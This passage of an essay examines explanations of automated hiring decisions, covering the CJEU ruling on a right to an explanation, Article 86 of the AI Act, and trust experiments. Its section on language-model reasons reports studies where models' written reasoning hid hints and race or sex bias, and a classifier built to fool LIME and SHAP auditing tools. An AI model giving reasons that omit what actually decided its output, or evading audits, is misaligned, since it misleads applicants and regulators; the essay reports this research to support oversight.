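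An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that CK had received enough information, so she went to court again. That court appointed an expert, who recommended giving her the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

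The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in terms she can understand, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

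This is sensible, but it still lets a company mention the missing certificate and omit the career gap. It would be safer to require companies to disclose every factor that could have changed the result on its own.

Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must also show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The right can still be slow in practice, as the Court ruled more than five years after CK first won.

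These rights may not help an applicant if a recruiter really made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions a deployer makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a human is involved. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A person has this right only if the decision significantly affects them, they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and no other EU law already provides the right.

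Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. But it covers only listed high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk does not apply until December 2, 2027, so applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 until then.

The rights under the GDPR could also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 that, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026), would turn the ban on most solely automated decisions into conditional permission. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, and would have more grounds to refuse requests for information. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change to automated decisions. Negotiations were still under way in July 2026,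 according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

### Experiments with users

Most experiments on explanations treat participants as users, who get advice from an AI system and decide whether to follow it. The recruiter is in this position, but the applicant isn't.

Users seem to trust an AI system more when they are given explanations. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined data from 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) and found a moderate positive correlation. More trust is desirable only when the system is right, and several experiments suggest that people given explanations also trust it more when it is wrong.

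In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A recruiter might also notice a contradiction in the tool's reasons, but only if she read them carefully.

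Experts can have the same difficulty. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients described in short case histories. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and rose by 2.9 percentage points with advice from a standard model. It rose by 4.4 points when the advice came with an explanation showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models reduced accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could have been due to chance.

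Explanations work better when they make advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI system's help. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. For a recruiter with ten seconds per application, a link to the line in the application that lowered the score would probably be more useful than a paragraph of reasons.

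### Experiments with people subject to decisions

Fewer experiments put people in the applicant's position. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) did so with 103 students on an online course. Other students marked their essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for lenient or harsh markers. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received a short explanation of the adjustment. When they received the original marks as well, the explanation no longer helped.

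This supports both sides of the dispute. A short account of the procedure helped the disappointed students, who most resemble the rejected applicant, while more detail cancelled the gain. But the students knew about the grading and could see their results, so the experiment can't show how someone would react on learning for the first time that software had ranked her.

Jakob Schoeffer, Niklas Kuehl and Yvette Machowski (2022), in *"There Is Not Enough Information"*, tested explanations of automated loan decisions. The amount of information participants received affected how well informed they felt, and those who felt better informed tended to find the system more trustworthy. The participants were judging a hypothetical loan, so they had less at stake than a real borrower.

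People may care more about the result than about any explanation. Ruotong Wang, Max Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told online workers that an algorithm would decide whether they got a valuable qualification. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than whether it was described as very biased against some groups. A regulator would therefore do better to test whether applicants who receive an explanation can find a mistake in their own case than to judge explanations by whether rejected applicants like them.

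### Reasons written by language models

If the ranking tool is a language model, it can easily produce a paragraph of reasons for each score. The paragraph may read like a recruiter's notes, but it does not necessarily describe what determined the score.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but they show that a fluent explanation can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

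*Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (2025) reports the same problem in hiring. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked language models to assess CVs that were identical except for details indicating the candidate's race or sex. When they added realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, with the models favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning contained no sign of this bias. The researchers found it by comparing many decisions, which a single rejected applicant can't do.

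Explanations produced by separate programs can fail too. LIME and SHAP are two popular programs that explain a model by testing it on altered inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real data but not on the artificial inputs these programs use, so the resulting explanations made it look harmless. A dishonest provider could do the same with a ranking tool, and an applicant would have no way to detect it.

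### Which explanations serve whom

Auditors and regulators most need an account of how the tool works, its documentation, and its results for all applicants, so they can look for proxies and compare groups. They also need the employer's justification for using the tool, because a technically sound tool may still be unsuitable for the job.

A court needs different evidence depending on the claim. It needs the selection rates for both sexes to decide whether the hiring tool disadvantages women, and the reasons for one woman's score add little. To decide whether the employer wronged a particular applicant, the court needs to know what lowered her score and whether a recruiter looked at her application. If the employer has to defend a practice that disadvantages one group, the court also needs to consider the employer's justification.

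The applicant herself needs to know that software ranked her, which facts about her lowered the score, and how to get a human to reconsider. Even excellent institutional oversight can't replace this explanation, because only she is likely to know that a date is wrong or that she spent the supposed career gap working abroad. Knowles and Richards are probably right that such explanations won't produce much trust in AI among people who never ask for one. But an employer can have a duty to give reasons whether or not doing so increases trust.

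Individual explanations also need oversight, because the person who receives one can't tell whether it is true. Regulators could take a random sample of the explanations an employer sent, change the fact each one gives as the reason, and run the hiring tool again. Suppose an applicant scored 64 and the employer told her the reason was a career gap. If she still scores 64 after regulators remove the gap, the employer gave her the wrong reason.
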